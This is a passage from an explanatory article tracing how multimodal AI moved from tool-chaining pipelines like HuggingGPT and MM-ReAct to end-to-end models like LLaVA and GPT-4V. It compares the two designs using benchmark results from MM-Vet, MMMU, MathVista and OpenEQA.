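where (x1, y1) is the top-left corner and (x2, y2) the bottom-right, and adds a sentence explaining the numbers. In a photograph of a man and a dog playing with a frisbee, the frisbee's corners were (63, 119) and (133, 177), and the man's were (66, 386) and (453, 604). Image coordinates count downwards from the top. The bottom of the frisbee is at 177 and the top of the man is at 386, so the frisbee is above him, as ChatGPT correctly answered. Four numbers are enough for this question, though they contain nothing about the objects' shapes or the way the man is facing.

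### HuggingGPT

In *Visual ChatGPT* and *MM-ReAct*, the controller's prompt had to include a description of every expert, and its room was limited. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) instead drew on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish trained models with written descriptions. The system supported 24 kinds of task involving text, images, sound and video, and handled each request in four stages.

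The first stage is task planning. ChatGPT receives the request, the list of task types and some worked examples, and writes a complete plan in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. To keep the format intact, Shen and colleagues slightly raised the probability of characters that JSON needs, such as curly brackets. A plan to describe a photograph aloud might look like this:

```json
[
  {"task": "image-to-text", "id": 0, "dep": [-1],
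   "args": {"image": "photo.jpg"}},
  {"task": "text-to-speech", "id": 1, "dep": [0],
   "args": {"text": "<resource>-0"}}
]
```

The `dep` field lists the tasks that must finish first, and −1 means there are none. The speech task depends on task 0 because it needs the description that task produces. The description doesn't exist yet when ChatGPT writes the plan, so the plan contains the placeholder `<resource>-0`, which the program later replaces. In other plans the placeholder stands for a file. One worked example detects a person's pose in a picture, then uses the resulting pose image to generate an image of a girl reading a book.

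The second stage is model selection. The plan names a type of task but no particular model, and Hugging Face has too many models to list in one prompt. The program therefore keeps only the models for the right type of task, ranks them by number of downloads, and shows ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few. ChatGPT picks one and gives a reason, again in JSON. Shen and colleagues thought downloads reflected quality to some extent, but the measure is crude, since a better model that has just come out will have few downloads and may be left off the list.

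In the third stage, task execution, the program runs the chosen models and replaces each placeholder with the actual result. Tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time. The program uses a local copy of a model if there is one, and otherwise calls Hugging Face's servers. In the last stage, response generation, ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their results, and writes an answer. The results may include bounding boxes with probabilities or a list of possible answers with scores, which give ChatGPT some indication of each model's confidence.

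In a larger example, the user asked for a new image based on a person's pose in an existing one, and a spoken description of the new image. ChatGPT planned six tasks: pose detection, image generation, object detection, image classification, captioning and speech.

In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT writes the whole plan before any expert runs, instead of planning through a ReAct loop. Shen and colleagues call this "global planning" and compare it with the step-by-step planning of agents such as AutoGPT, which takes many more calls to the language model and can fall into an endless loop after one mistake. A global plan takes a single call, but nothing guarantees that each step is right or that the plan is the best one. It also can't change in response to a surprising result, which may be why broad plans suit this design. When a user wanted a picture described in as much detail as possible, ChatGPT scheduled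 five overlapping tasks at the start: captioning, classification, object detection, segmentation (outlining the regions of a picture) and question answering.

### How the three designs compare

| | Visual ChatGPT | MM-ReAct | HuggingGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans | The language model, one step at a time | The language model, one step at a time | The language model, all at once |
| What passes from controller to expert | File names and short instructions | A watchword, a request and a file path | A JSON plan, filled in by a program |
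| What passes back to the controller | Mostly file names, sometimes a caption or an answer | Captions, tags, transcribed text and coordinates | File names, text, labels, boxes and scores |
| Can the controller look again? | Yes, after every result | Yes, after every result | Only when the user sends another message |
| What the paper measured | No accuracy figures, only sample conversations | No accuracy figures, only examples | Quality of plans, and human ratings of each stage |

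The step-by-step designs could look at a picture again, which was their main advantage for understanding pictures. Developers kept the loop after controllers began to accept images. *VisSearch-Bench* (2026) tests current multimodal models in a ReAct loop with up to 30 rounds of searching. Their tools include image cropping, so a model can examine part of a picture instead of relying on another description. Choosing tools well is still hard, even for models that can see the images directly. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which offers 511 tools, the best of 12 models succeeded 48.8% of the time.

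The papers on Visual ChatGPT and MM-ReAct rely on demonstrations, so they show that the designs could work but not how often they did. In the MM-ReAct paper, Yang and colleagues said it was hard to produce accuracy figures because no suitable labelled tests existed. Benchmark scores for MM-ReAct came only later. They also compared MM-ReAct with PaLM-E, an end-to-end multimodal model from Google, on a few examples, and concluded that text prompts were as effective as expensive joint training. A few chosen examples can't support that conclusion. In one, PaLM-E predicted that a robot would fall, while MM-ReAct replied that it couldn't predict the robot's future actions.

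Even the selected demonstrations contain mistakes. In one, MM-ReAct transcribed the costs of fuelling three petrol cars and charging three electric ones from two bar charts, then compared the averages. It gave averages of $101.07 and $18.66, a difference of $82.41, but the correct averages of the numbers it transcribed are $94.69 and $22.22, a difference of $72.47. The experts had supplied the numbers, but ChatGPT did the arithmetic itself, and the printed exchange shows no use of the mathematics tool.

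HuggingGPT's sample conversations include a different kind of error. A user asked for an edge drawing of a photograph, then for a new picture based on the drawing. The second plan used `example.jpg`, the original photograph, as input instead of the drawing. Visual ChatGPT chained its file names to prevent this kind of error.

HuggingGPT's planning test wouldn't have counted that mistake, because it scored only the types of task in a plan and ignored which file or text each task received. GPT-4 generated the reference plans for 3,497 requests, which made up most of the test, so those scores measure agreement with GPT-4 more than correctness. Expert annotators wrote reference plans for another 46 complex requests. GPT-4's own plans matched 41% of these when the tasks formed a simple sequence and 58% when they had branching dependencies. People also judged the final results for 130 requests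 and considered 63% successful when GPT-3.5 was the controller. These tests are limited, but of the three systems' original papers, only HuggingGPT's gives any idea of how often its system failed.

### Writing the instructions as a program

VisProg and ViperGPT have the language model write a program that calls the experts. In VisProg, GPT-3 receives sample instructions with matching programs, then writes a program for a new instruction without any information about the picture. Each line calls one of 20 modules and stores the result under a name that later lines can use. To find out whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people in helmets, the program locates the people, crops the picture to one side of them, and uses a question-answering model to check that part for a truck. The program can pass crops, boxes and outlines directly from one expert to another, so the text consists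 mainly of the program and some of the answers.

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) went further by having Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, produce ordinary Python. Codex received a description of the available functions but not the code inside them. To work out how many muffins each child could have for it to be fair, the program found eight muffins and two children and divided eight by two. Python did the division, so the system avoided the kind of arithmetic error that MM-ReAct made with the charts. A program can also respond to what the experts find. To pick out a drink without alcohol, one program identified each drink in turn, used GPT-3 to check whether it contained alcohol, and returned the first that didn't. But Codex has to allow for the possible findings before any expert has examined the picture, and if the detector misses a child, the program divides by the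 wrong number.

The VisProg and ViperGPT papers report accuracy on standard tests, unlike those on Visual ChatGPT and MM-ReAct. On a sample from GQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, VisProg scored 50.5% with a majority vote over five runs and 48.2% in a single run with randomly chosen examples. Its question-answering model alone scored 47.8%. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, which it used for simple questions, and 72.1% for the best system trained on the task. ViperGPT had a larger lead over systems without task-specific training on RefCOCO, which tests finding an object from a description. It scored 72.0%, compared with 58.6% for the best earlier system without such training and 94.0% for a trained one.

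Gupta and Kembhavi also examined about 100 cases for each of their tasks to see where VisProg went wrong. On GQA, the most common cause of error was an incorrect program, which affected 16% of cases. When VisProg had to label people and objects using outside knowledge, the most common cause was the list of names that GPT-3 supplied. Users could inspect the steps and reword their instructions, for example by writing "most recent CEO of IBM" instead of "CEO of IBM". Rewording raised the labelling score, which combines precision and recall, from 63.7% to 75.7%. Researchers were still building on VisProg in late 2025, when *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) used a newer language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write the programs and then trained the visual experts on them.

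## When did models that take in images directly replace the pipelines?

General assistants replaced their pipelines in stages. ChatGPT began accepting images in September 2023 and passed them directly to a multimodal model. GPT-4o did the same for speech in 2024, and in March 2025 ChatGPT stopped creating images by sending written prompts to a separate image generator. The pipelines were displaced only in the sense that the big general-purpose assistants don't depend on written descriptions of what users show them. Many other systems still pass text between models.

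The two designs coexisted from the start. DeepMind published Flamingo in April 2022, the same month as Socratic Models, and Salesforce published BLIP-2 two months before the three controller systems. For most of 2022 and 2023, the designs differed mainly in who could use them.

### Four ways to feed image vectors to a language model

In *Flamingo* (2022), Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues froze an image encoder and a language model and trained only the parts connecting them. The encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, and a small network called the Perceiver Resampler reduces the grid to 64 vectors, whatever the size of the picture. Flamingo feeds these vectors into new layers between the language model's existing ones, rather than adding them to the sequence of words as Frozen did. For each position in the text, the new layers compute how relevant each visual vector is and bring in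 a weighted mixture of the vectors, an operation called cross-attention.

New layers full of random weights would normally wreck the language model's output. To prevent this, each one has a gate:

h → h + tanh(α) · f(h, v),

where h is the language model's internal state, v the visual vectors, f the new layer and α a learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers add nothing at first, and the system begins by writing exactly what the original language model would have written. Training then opens the gates.

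Flamingo also had far more training data than Frozen. DeepMind trained it on 43 million web pages, with pictures left in place among the text, plus about 2.1 billion image-text pairs and 27 million short videos. The largest version had 80 billion parameters, of which DeepMind trained 10.2 billion. DeepMind did not release Flamingo, so outsiders couldn't build on it directly.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, greatly reduced the compute needed to make the connection, and they did release their model. Their Q-Former, a small network between the frozen encoder and the frozen language model, has 32 learned vectors called queries. Each query collects information from the encoder's output by cross-attention. One of their encoders represents a picture as 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the Q-Former passes on 32 vectors of 768, about a tenth as many numbers. A last layer converts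 these to the length of the language model's word embeddings, and they go in front of the question.

The Q-Former first learned from image-text pairs, without a language model attached, to pick out the visual details that the text mentioned. The researchers then attached the language model and trained the Q-Former to help it produce the right words. They trained 188 million parameters, 54 times fewer than DeepMind had trained, and the largest version took less than nine days on one machine with 16 graphics processors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents this arrangement, a small trained bridge between two frozen models, as a template for the field.

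PaLM-E, which Google researchers published in March 2023, places image vectors in the same sequence as the words, at any point in a sentence. Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, define element i of that sequence as

xᵢ = γ(wᵢ) if it is a word, or xᵢ = φ(O)ᵢ if it comes from an observation O,

where γ looks up a word's embedding and φ is an encoder that turns the observation into several vectors of the same length. An observation can be a photograph or a list of numbers giving the position and size of objects in front of a robot. The largest version joined a 540-billion-parameter language model to a 22-billion-parameter image encoder. When the researchers trained the language model as well, larger ones lost less of their ability with language. That eased the worry, which Frozen's results had supported, that further training would damage what a language model already knew.

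LLaVA, from April 2023, has the simplest connection of the four. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took the grid of vectors Z from a CLIP encoder and multiplied it by a single learned matrix:

H = W · Z.

Each vector in H has the same length as a word embedding and goes into the sequence as if it were a word. The first stage of training updated only W, using 595,000 captioned images. The second updated both W and the language model, using 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about pictures. Both stages ran on eight GPUs.

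| | Flamingo | BLIP-2 | PaLM-E | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2022 | January 2023 | March 2023 | April 2023 |
| Visual vectors per image | 64 | 32 | Depends on the encoder | The encoder's grid |
| Where they enter | New layers inside the language model | In front of the text | Anywhere in the text | Before or after the first question |
| What the researchers trained | The resampler and the new layers | The Q-Former and one linear layer | The encoders, and in some versions the language model | One matrix, then the language model too |

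The case for pipelines in 2022 was that language models were closed, training was expensive and data was missing. By the spring of 2023, each of these was less of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues used Vicuna, a language model built on Meta's LLaMA, whose weights anyone could download, and their training was cheap. They still lacked examples of people asking an assistant about pictures, so they had another language model write them.

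That language model was GPT-4, which at the time accepted only text from them. For each picture, it received captions that people had written and a list of objects with their coordinates. Given captions about people packing luggage into a black vehicle in an underground garage, for example, it wrote questions such as what challenges the people faced, and answered them as if it were looking at the scene. This is caption-then-reason, used to make training data instead of to answer users. Similarly, for BLIP-2's training, a captioner wrote ten captions for each web image, CLIP ranked them together with the original, and the best two became training data. Zeng and colleagues had produced their final captions in almost the same way. Text interfaces therefore helped to build the models that replaced them, and any detail missing from the text was also missing from those training examples.

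### From Socratic Models to PaLM-E

Andy Zeng, Brian Ichter, Vincent Vanhoucke and Pete Florence worked on both Socratic Models and PaLM-E. One PaLM-E demonstration returned to the earlier paper's questions about a person's day. The model received three photographs, the times they were taken, and a question about what the person had eaten for lunch and when. Its answer was a sandwich at 12:45 pm. Driess and colleagues compare this to the earlier work, "but end-to-end all in one model". The language model no longer needed a written log of what was in the pictures, although the times were still text.

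They changed the design because of robotics, arguing that a language model that receives only text lacks the information it needs for tasks that depend on the geometry of a scene. In the Socratic robot demonstration, an object detector had reduced the table to a list of blocks and bowls.

Zeng and colleagues had already expected joint training to be preferable where data was plentiful, so it would be too strong to call this a conversion. PaLM-E also replaced only part of the older arrangement, the link from the camera to the language model. It still output each step of its plan as text, which separately trained control models turned into robot movements.

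### GPT-4 arrives, but without pictures for most people

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same month that Visual ChatGPT, MM-ReAct and HuggingGPT appeared. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that accepts images and text and produces text. In its announcement, however, OpenAI called image input a research preview that was not publicly available. OpenAI was preparing the feature with a single partner, and developers with access to GPT-4 could send it only text.

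According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), GPT-4V finished training in 2022, so researchers were still building elaborate pipelines to describe pictures to OpenAI's text-only models after the company had trained a model that could take in images directly. Few people outside the company had any other way to combine its language models with images.

The MM-ReAct paper responded to the announcement by comparing its system with OpenAI's published demonstrations. Yang and colleagues also replaced the GPT-3.5 controller with the text-only GPT-4, and the new version correctly answered a physics question that the old one had got wrong. The upgrade was quick and needed no training. But they listed converting pictures into words among the system's limitations, since it might not be the best approach for some visual tasks.

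OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4's architecture or order of training to settle whether the model was natively multimodal, but it was end-to-end either way. Its system card describes pre-training on a large collection of text and image data, which sounds like joint training. But *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality* (Lambert, 2025) describes models like GPT-4 as fine-tuned to also accept visual content.

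### September 2023: pictures go to the model, speech goes through text

OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) announced a wider release on 25 September. Paying users would be able to discuss pictures with ChatGPT within two weeks. Multimodal versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled the images.

The same announcement introduced voice conversations, which used a cascade of three models even though ChatGPT could now take in images directly. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed the user's words, ChatGPT replied in text, and a third model read the reply aloud. Relying on text was perhaps easier to accept for speech because a transcript preserves most of the words a person says.

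The partner from March was Be My Eyes, which makes an app for blind people and people with low vision. Between March and early August, nearly 200 of them tested a tool based on GPT-4V, OpenAI's name for GPT-4 with vision. OpenAI reports that by September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers complained that the tool sometimes made basic errors with great confidence, such as reporting a menu item that wasn't there. The tool used text to describe images to people, rather than to pass information between models as the pipelines had.

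Microsoft researchers also had early access. In *The Dawn of LMMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) explored GPT-4V through a large set of examples. Six of the seven authors had also co-written the MM-ReAct paper. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) lists the study among the main works on the model. The study offers few benchmark scores, and its authors warn that they selected the examples and that some worked only with carefully designed prompts.

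Yang and colleagues still see a use for tools. They observe that the expert models in earlier systems returned their results to the language model as text. Visual ChatGPT could create a picture, but its controller could not see it. They sketch what a controller with vision could do, using examples they wrote by hand. In one, GPT-4V counts the people wearing helmets in a photograph. It calls a person detector, which returns eight sets of coordinates, then a cropping tool, which returns a picture of each person, and it checks each picture for a helmet.

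A second sketch addresses a gap that Visual ChatGPT had left for future work. GPT-4V writes a prompt for an image generator and compares the resulting picture with the user's reference photograph. The generated dog is the wrong breed, so GPT-4V adds "pug" to the prompt and the generator runs again.

For a while the two approaches looked like equals. The Microsoft survey by Li and colleagues, also from September 2023, has one chapter on training multimodal models and another on chaining tools. Chunyuan Li, who had worked on LLaVA, led the chapter on training, and Linjie Li, who had worked on MM-ReAct, led the one on chaining. The training chapter ends with the question of how close researchers were to OpenAI's multimodal GPT-4, which suggests that they saw it as the standard.

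### Gemini and GPT-4o

Google introduced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 as a model designed to be multimodal from the start. Google said it could take in text, images, audio and video directly. GPT-4o followed in May 2024, and its single network could replace the three-model cascade used for voice conversations and answer faster.

The new designs were not obviously better at everything. Lambert recalls that when GPT-4o launched, many people asked whether it was worse than its predecessor. By March 2025 he no longer considered that complaint reasonable, but he still thought it was an open question whether training on several kinds of data gives a model a fundamental advantage as it grows. By then the major assistants normally took in images directly, however they had been trained. End-to-end input had displaced the pipelines in these products, and native training was only one way to get it.

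### Image generation stops going through a prompt

Models continued to communicate through text for longer in image generation than in image input. When a ChatGPT user asked for a picture, GPT-4o rewrote the request as a more detailed prompt and sent it to DALL-E 3, a separate text-to-image model. As Lambert explains, people preferred the pictures made from rewritten prompts. But the two models shared no embeddings, so DALL-E 3 could make little use of a picture the user supplied. Visual ChatGPT was less restrictive in this respect, because its controller could pass on a file name and let the next model open the original picture.

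OpenAI showed examples of GPT-4o's image output at the model's launch in May 2024, but users waited more than ten months for the feature (Willison, *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025). On 25 March 2025, OpenAI announced an image generator built into GPT-4o itself (OpenAI, *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025). It replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT the same day (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT’s image generation capabilities*, 2025). Google had widened access to image output from Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly earlier that month, Android Authority reported.

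In his standard test, Willison uploads a photograph of himself and asks the model to turn it into a selfie with a bear. If the image generator receives only text, it can only produce a man who fits a description. GPT-4o could use the photograph itself, and it returned a selfie with a grizzly.

The change also made faults easier to trace. Image generators tended to draw an elephant when the user asked for an image without one. Lambert argues that with two models, it was hard to tell whether the rewritten prompt or the generator was responsible, and the company had to manage the behaviour of both. A person could read the rewritten prompt, but the generator might still not follow it.

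OpenAI has not fully explained how the new generator works. Lambert's best guess is that GPT-4o first produces a rough image piece by piece, the way it produces text, and that a diffusion model (a network that turns noise into an image in small steps) then refines it. If he is right, ChatGPT still used two models in sequence, but the first passed the second a draft image instead of a prompt.

### Reasoning with cropped images

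In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. While reasoning, it could crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture, then continue with the new picture in its context. This process resembles the hand-written helmet-counting example in the 2023 paper MM-ReAct.

In MM-ReAct, the controller sent requests and received observations as text. With o3, the request is still text, such as a short piece of code that specifies a file and the corners of a rectangle, but the observation is an image. The model's encoder turns the image into vectors, which join the earlier ones.

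Cropping a picture and encoding it again helps because an encoder represents each picture with a limited number of vectors. Suppose it produces 64, as Flamingo's does, and a street sign fills 1% of a photograph. The sign has to share those 64 vectors with the buildings, the traffic and the sky. If the photograph is cropped to the sign, all 64 vectors represent the sign. The crop can recover detail that the first encoding lost, as long as the original file contains it.

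A cropping tool might have helped MM-ReAct with the two-part comic if its controller had been able to receive images. The controller would have received each half as a picture with the words still in place, instead of a single list covering both halves. A model can still crop the wrong area or misread the crop.

### What became of the projects

The controller systems gradually moved away from vision. Microsoft renamed the Visual ChatGPT repository TaskMatrix, the name of a plan to connect language models to millions of software services. HuggingGPT's code is in a Microsoft repository called JARVIS. The team later added two projects there that are not specifically about images: TaskBench, a test of how well language models plan the use of tools, and EasyTool, a method for shortening tool descriptions.

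Hugging Face launched its own version of these pipelines, Transformers Agents, in May 2023 as part of its main software library. It gave a language model a list of tools, including a captioner and a speech recogniser, and had the model write Python code to call them. At the end of 2024 the company introduced a separate library, smolagents, as the successor. Its agents also write Python, and in January 2025 Hugging Face added support for models that receive images directly, so an agent could work from a screenshot of a web page.

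In all three cases, language models that plan a task and call tools became more common, while the captioning tools that had described pictures to them became optional.

### What the leading models take in and produce

By 2026 many of the largest models with published designs accepted images. An and colleagues drew on open-source releases and published technical reports to list 43 models released up to May 2026 that meet their definition of native. Every listed model with more than 100 billion parameters takes in text, images and video, and produces only text. Of these, only MiMo-V2.5 also takes in audio. The largest, Kimi K2.5, has a trillion parameters.

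The list also includes models that produce several kinds of output, but they are smaller. LongCat-Next, for example, has 68.5 billion parameters and both takes in and produces text, images and audio. OpenAI's and Google's closed assistants have offered direct speech and image output since 2025.

Models that handle images directly therefore replaced pipelines more completely for input than for output. An assistant whose model produces only text still needs a separate generator to make a picture, and the simplest way to direct it is with a written prompt. Such generators were still in use in late November 2026, when Willison published a post whose title compares them unfavourably with illustrations that a language model draws by writing code.

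## How did the two designs score on the same questions?

In the most direct comparison of the two designs, MM-ReAct beat every open end-to-end model but scored well below GPT-4V. *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested each system on the same 218 questions about 200 images. MM-ReAct, with GPT-4 as its controller, scored 44.6%, compared with 32.9% for the best open end-to-end model, a version of LLaVA, and 67.7% for GPT-4V. The gap varied widely by skill, and some of it probably came from differences other than the interface.

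### How MM-Vet works

Questions in older tests such as VQAv2 mostly need one or two skills. Yu and colleagues wanted questions that combine several, and labelled each with the skills it needs from a list of six: recognition (which includes counting), reading text, knowledge, writing longer answers, spatial awareness and maths. One question asks how many gallons of supreme gasoline $50 would buy at the price in the picture, which takes reading and maths. Others ask how many tomatoes there are, what is to the right of the shampoo, or what a meme means.

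Answers range from a single number to an essay of 150 words, so GPT-4 did the marking. It received the question, the correct answer, the system's answer and seven marked examples, and gave a score sᵢ from 0 to 1. In some of the examples an equation has two solutions, −1 and −5, and an answer with only one of them gets 0.5. The total score is the average over all N questions:

S = 100% × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

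The score for each skill is the same average, taken over only the questions that need that skill. GPT-4's marks varied slightly from run to run, so Yu and colleagues had it mark everything five times.

On 138 of MM-ReAct's answers to questions with objective solutions, GPT-4's marks differed from human marks by an average of 0.042, compared with 0.273 for a program that looked for keywords. This is close agreement, but the comparison didn't cover the longer and more subjective answers. For those, GPT-4 was marking text it had written itself as MM-ReAct's controller, and it may have given its own style higher marks.

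### Strong on text, weak on objects

| Skill | Transformers Agent with GPT-4 | MM-ReAct with GPT-3.5 | LLaVA-13B (LLaMA-2) | MM-ReAct with GPT-4 | GPT-4V, first version | GPT-4V Turbo, high detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 18.2 | 24.2 | 39.2 | 33.1 | 67.5 | 62.9 |
| Reading text | 3.9 | 31.5 | 22.7 | 65.7 | 68.3 | 75.9 |
| Knowledge | 2.2 | 21.5 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
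| Writing | 3.2 | 20.7 | 29.3 | 35.0 | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| Spatial | 12.4 | 32.3 | 29.6 | 56.8 | 69.4 | 76.8 |
| Maths | 4.0 | 26.2 | 7.7 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 69.5 |
| Total | 13.4 | 27.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

MM-ReAct nearly matched the first version of GPT-4V on reading text, scoring 65.7% against 68.3%. That makes sense, because words in a picture are already language, so an OCR tool can pass them on with little loss. On maths the pipeline scored higher, with 69.2% against 58.6%. It had a tool called PAL, which has the language model write a short program and leaves the arithmetic to the computer. But judging by the steps in which the scores rise, only 26 questions involved maths, so the 10.6-point lead amounts to fewer than three questions. GPT-4V Turbo, a later version, matched the pipeline's maths score.

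On recognition, however, MM-ReAct scored only 33.1%, about half of GPT-4V's 67.5% and below LLaVA's 39.2%. On questions that needed only recognition, such as counting the tomatoes, it scored 33.0% and GPT-4V scored 89.2%. BLIP-2 scored 65.1% on the same questions with a far smaller language model than GPT-4, and InstructBLIP-14B, a related model with further training, scored 74.3%. When the answer was something visible in the picture, a powerful controller helped little if the experts' output didn't include it.

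The pipeline scored 56.8% on spatial questions, which Yu and colleagues credit to the OCR and captioning tools that gave GPT-4 the positions of words and objects. The advantage was mostly in questions about text, where coordinates seem to be a good substitute for the image. When a question combined spatial awareness with reading, MM-ReAct scored 69.2% and GPT-4V 68.6%. When it combined spatial awareness with recognition, as in naming the object to the left of a laptop, MM-ReAct fell to 25.0%, LLaVA scored 58.3% and GPT-4V scored 83.3%. There were only about a dozen questions of this second kind, so the exact figures are rough, but the drop is large.

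The comparison with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave a similar result. Bard didn't accept pictures of people's faces, so Yu and colleagues used the 168 questions it did accept. Bard scored 53.5% and MM-ReAct 48.1%. The pipeline led on reading, spatial awareness and maths, where it scored 72.0% to Bard's 39.6%, and trailed by 22 points on recognition. Yu and colleagues didn't know how Bard worked internally, so its score isn't firm evidence for either design.

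Vectors can lose detail too. GPT-4V Turbo has a setting for how finely it processes an image. Switching it from high to low detail barely changed the model's recognition score, but cut its reading score from 75.9% to 59.2% and its maths score from 69.5% to 46.2%. At low detail, the end-to-end model scored lower than MM-ReAct on both reading and maths, presumably because small print had become illegible before it reached the language part.

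### How much of this was the interface?

The other columns of the table make it hard to attribute the 23-point gap between MM-ReAct and GPT-4V to passing text between models.

Changing only the controller made a big difference. With GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, MM-ReAct scored 27.9%, below four open end-to-end models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Its reading score was 31.5%, less than half its score with GPT-4, even though both versions used the same OCR service. The reading score therefore also depends on how well the controller calls the OCR tool and uses its output.

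The experts mattered at least as much. Transformers Agent, Hugging Face's pipeline, also used GPT-4 as its controller but scored only 13.4%, 31 points below MM-ReAct. That difference is larger than the gap between MM-ReAct and GPT-4V. Transformers Agent relied on openly available models, including a captioner, a question-answering model and a document reader, while MM-ReAct used Microsoft's commercial services and web search. The two pipelines also differed in their prompts and in how they called tools.

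MM-ReAct's lead over LLaVA is not good evidence in favour of text either, because MM-ReAct had GPT-4 and a set of commercial vision tools, while LLaVA had a 13-billion-parameter language model and a modest amount of public training data. LLaVA's own score depended on such choices. An earlier 13-billion-parameter version built on Vicuna scored 26.4%, and the LLaMA-2 version scored 32.9%. Yu and colleagues credit the stronger language model for the improvement, but their summary of the models also lists different training data for the two versions.

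GPT-4V and MM-ReAct with GPT-4 are the closest pair, since both use some form of GPT-4, but Microsoft's tools examined the pictures in MM-ReAct and OpenAI's image encoder examined them in GPT-4V. If MM-ReAct gets the number of tomatoes wrong, the captioner may be a weak expert that miscounted them, or it may have had the information but lost it at the text interface by writing only "tomatoes on a table". MM-Vet scores don't distinguish these errors. A later benchmark, CaptionQA, directly tests how well captions can stand in for images.

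Six of the eight people who created MM-Vet had also co-written the MM-ReAct paper. The overlap hardly suggests favouritism, since they published a ranking that another company's end-to-end model won easily. But they chose the questions, and MM-ReAct had dedicated tools for two of the six skills tested, reading and maths. A test with more receipts and fewer photographs would have brought the totals closer together. Yu and colleagues warn that an overall ranking depends heavily on the mix of questions, so they report scores by skill.

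### Language models with a written description

Three other benchmarks from the same period included caption-then-reason, the simpler design PICa had used, in which the language model cannot request more information about the image.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is in *MMMU*, a set of 11,550 college-level questions with pictures such as diagrams, medical scans and sheet music. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested LLaVA-1.5-13B with the images, and tested its language model, Vicuna-13B, with and without captions written by LLaVA-1.5. Vicuna scored 31.0% from the question alone and 32.7% with a caption, while LLaVA scored 33.6%. The language model FLAN-T5-XXL scored 31.2% alone and 31.9% with a caption, while the version of BLIP-2 built on it scored 34.0%. The language models aren't perfectly matched, since training LLaVA had changed Vicuna's weights, but the match is much closer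 than any in MM-Vet.

Replacing the image with text therefore lowered the score by about one point in the first pair and two in the second. With 10,500 questions in the test set, each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point, so the smaller gap could be chance. Yue and colleagues concluded from the poor results with captions and OCR that their questions need a deeper joint interpretation of image and text. That may be true, but direct access to the image hardly helped these language models either. GPT-4 scored 33.8% without any picture, about the same as LLaVA and BLIP-2 with one. The smaller models probably lacked the knowledge or reasoning to use the information they were given.

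GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the same questions, so images could be very useful to a strong enough model. But Yue and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 with captions, so the MMMU results don't show how much of that improvement a good description would have produced.

*MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the two designs on mathematical questions about charts, tables, diagrams and photographs. In the pipeline, GPT-4 received a caption from Bard and any text that an OCR program found, with its position, then wrote a Python program to calculate the answer. It scored 33.9% on a sample of 1,000 questions, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4V and 60.3% for people. Bard scored 34.8% when it answered directly from the images. GPT-4 did almost as well from Bard's captions and the OCR text, perhaps because its better reasoning made up for what the captions left out.

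Descriptions helped with some types of question but not others. Adding the caption and OCR text to the same program-writing method raised GPT-4's score on word problems with pictures or tables from 8.1% to 30.6%, but lowered its score on textbook questions from 44.9% to 39.9%. A question about a table of sweet prices was easy because the OCR text contained every name and price, and GPT-4 only had to add two prices. Lu and colleagues blamed the failures on captions that described the mathematics badly, OCR that could not detect shapes, and weak mathematical reasoning.

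In one number puzzle, Bard's caption and GPT-4's reasoning both contained errors. The caption correctly listed 4, 5, 7, 10, 14, 19, 25 and 32, but added that each number was one more than the last. The gaps actually grow by one each time, so the next number is 40. GPT-4 had all the numbers it needed, yet it answered 42 when it reasoned in words and 39 when it wrote a program. GPT-4V answered correctly. In another question, the correct answer was that 3/11 of a shape was blue. Bard described a circle with four differently coloured parts, so GPT-4 lacked the facts it needed. GPT-4V had the picture but still answered incorrectly, giving 8/11.

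OpenEQA contains questions about places that someone has recorded on video, such as where they left a remote control. According to the survey *Aligning Cyber Space with Physical World* (2024), OpenEQA compared "blind" language models, which receive only the question, with "Socratic" ones, which also receive a text description of the recording, and with models that receive several frames. In the results reprinted in *R4* (2025), GPT-4 scored 33.5% blind and 43.6% with captions from LLaVA-1.5, while GPT-4V scored 55.3% and people scored 86.8%.

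Two other Socratic versions gave GPT-4 a text scene graph, which lists the objects in a place and how they relate to one another. They scored 36.5% and 38.9%, so this more structured description was less useful than ordinary captions. *Embodied VideoAgent* (2025) lists the same scores for the caption version and the weaker scene-graph version.

A rough way to compare the three benchmarks is to work out how much of the benefit of the image came through in the text:

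share recovered = (T − B) / (D − B),

where B is the score without the image, T the score with a written description, and D the score of a model that receives the image directly.

| Test | Language model | B | T | D | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | GPT-4 | 29.2 | 33.9 | 49.9 (GPT-4V) | 23% |
| MMMU | FLAN-T5-XXL | 31.2 | 31.9 | 34.0 (BLIP-2) | 25% |
| OpenEQA | GPT-4 | 33.5 | 43.6 | 55.3 (GPT-4V) | 46% |
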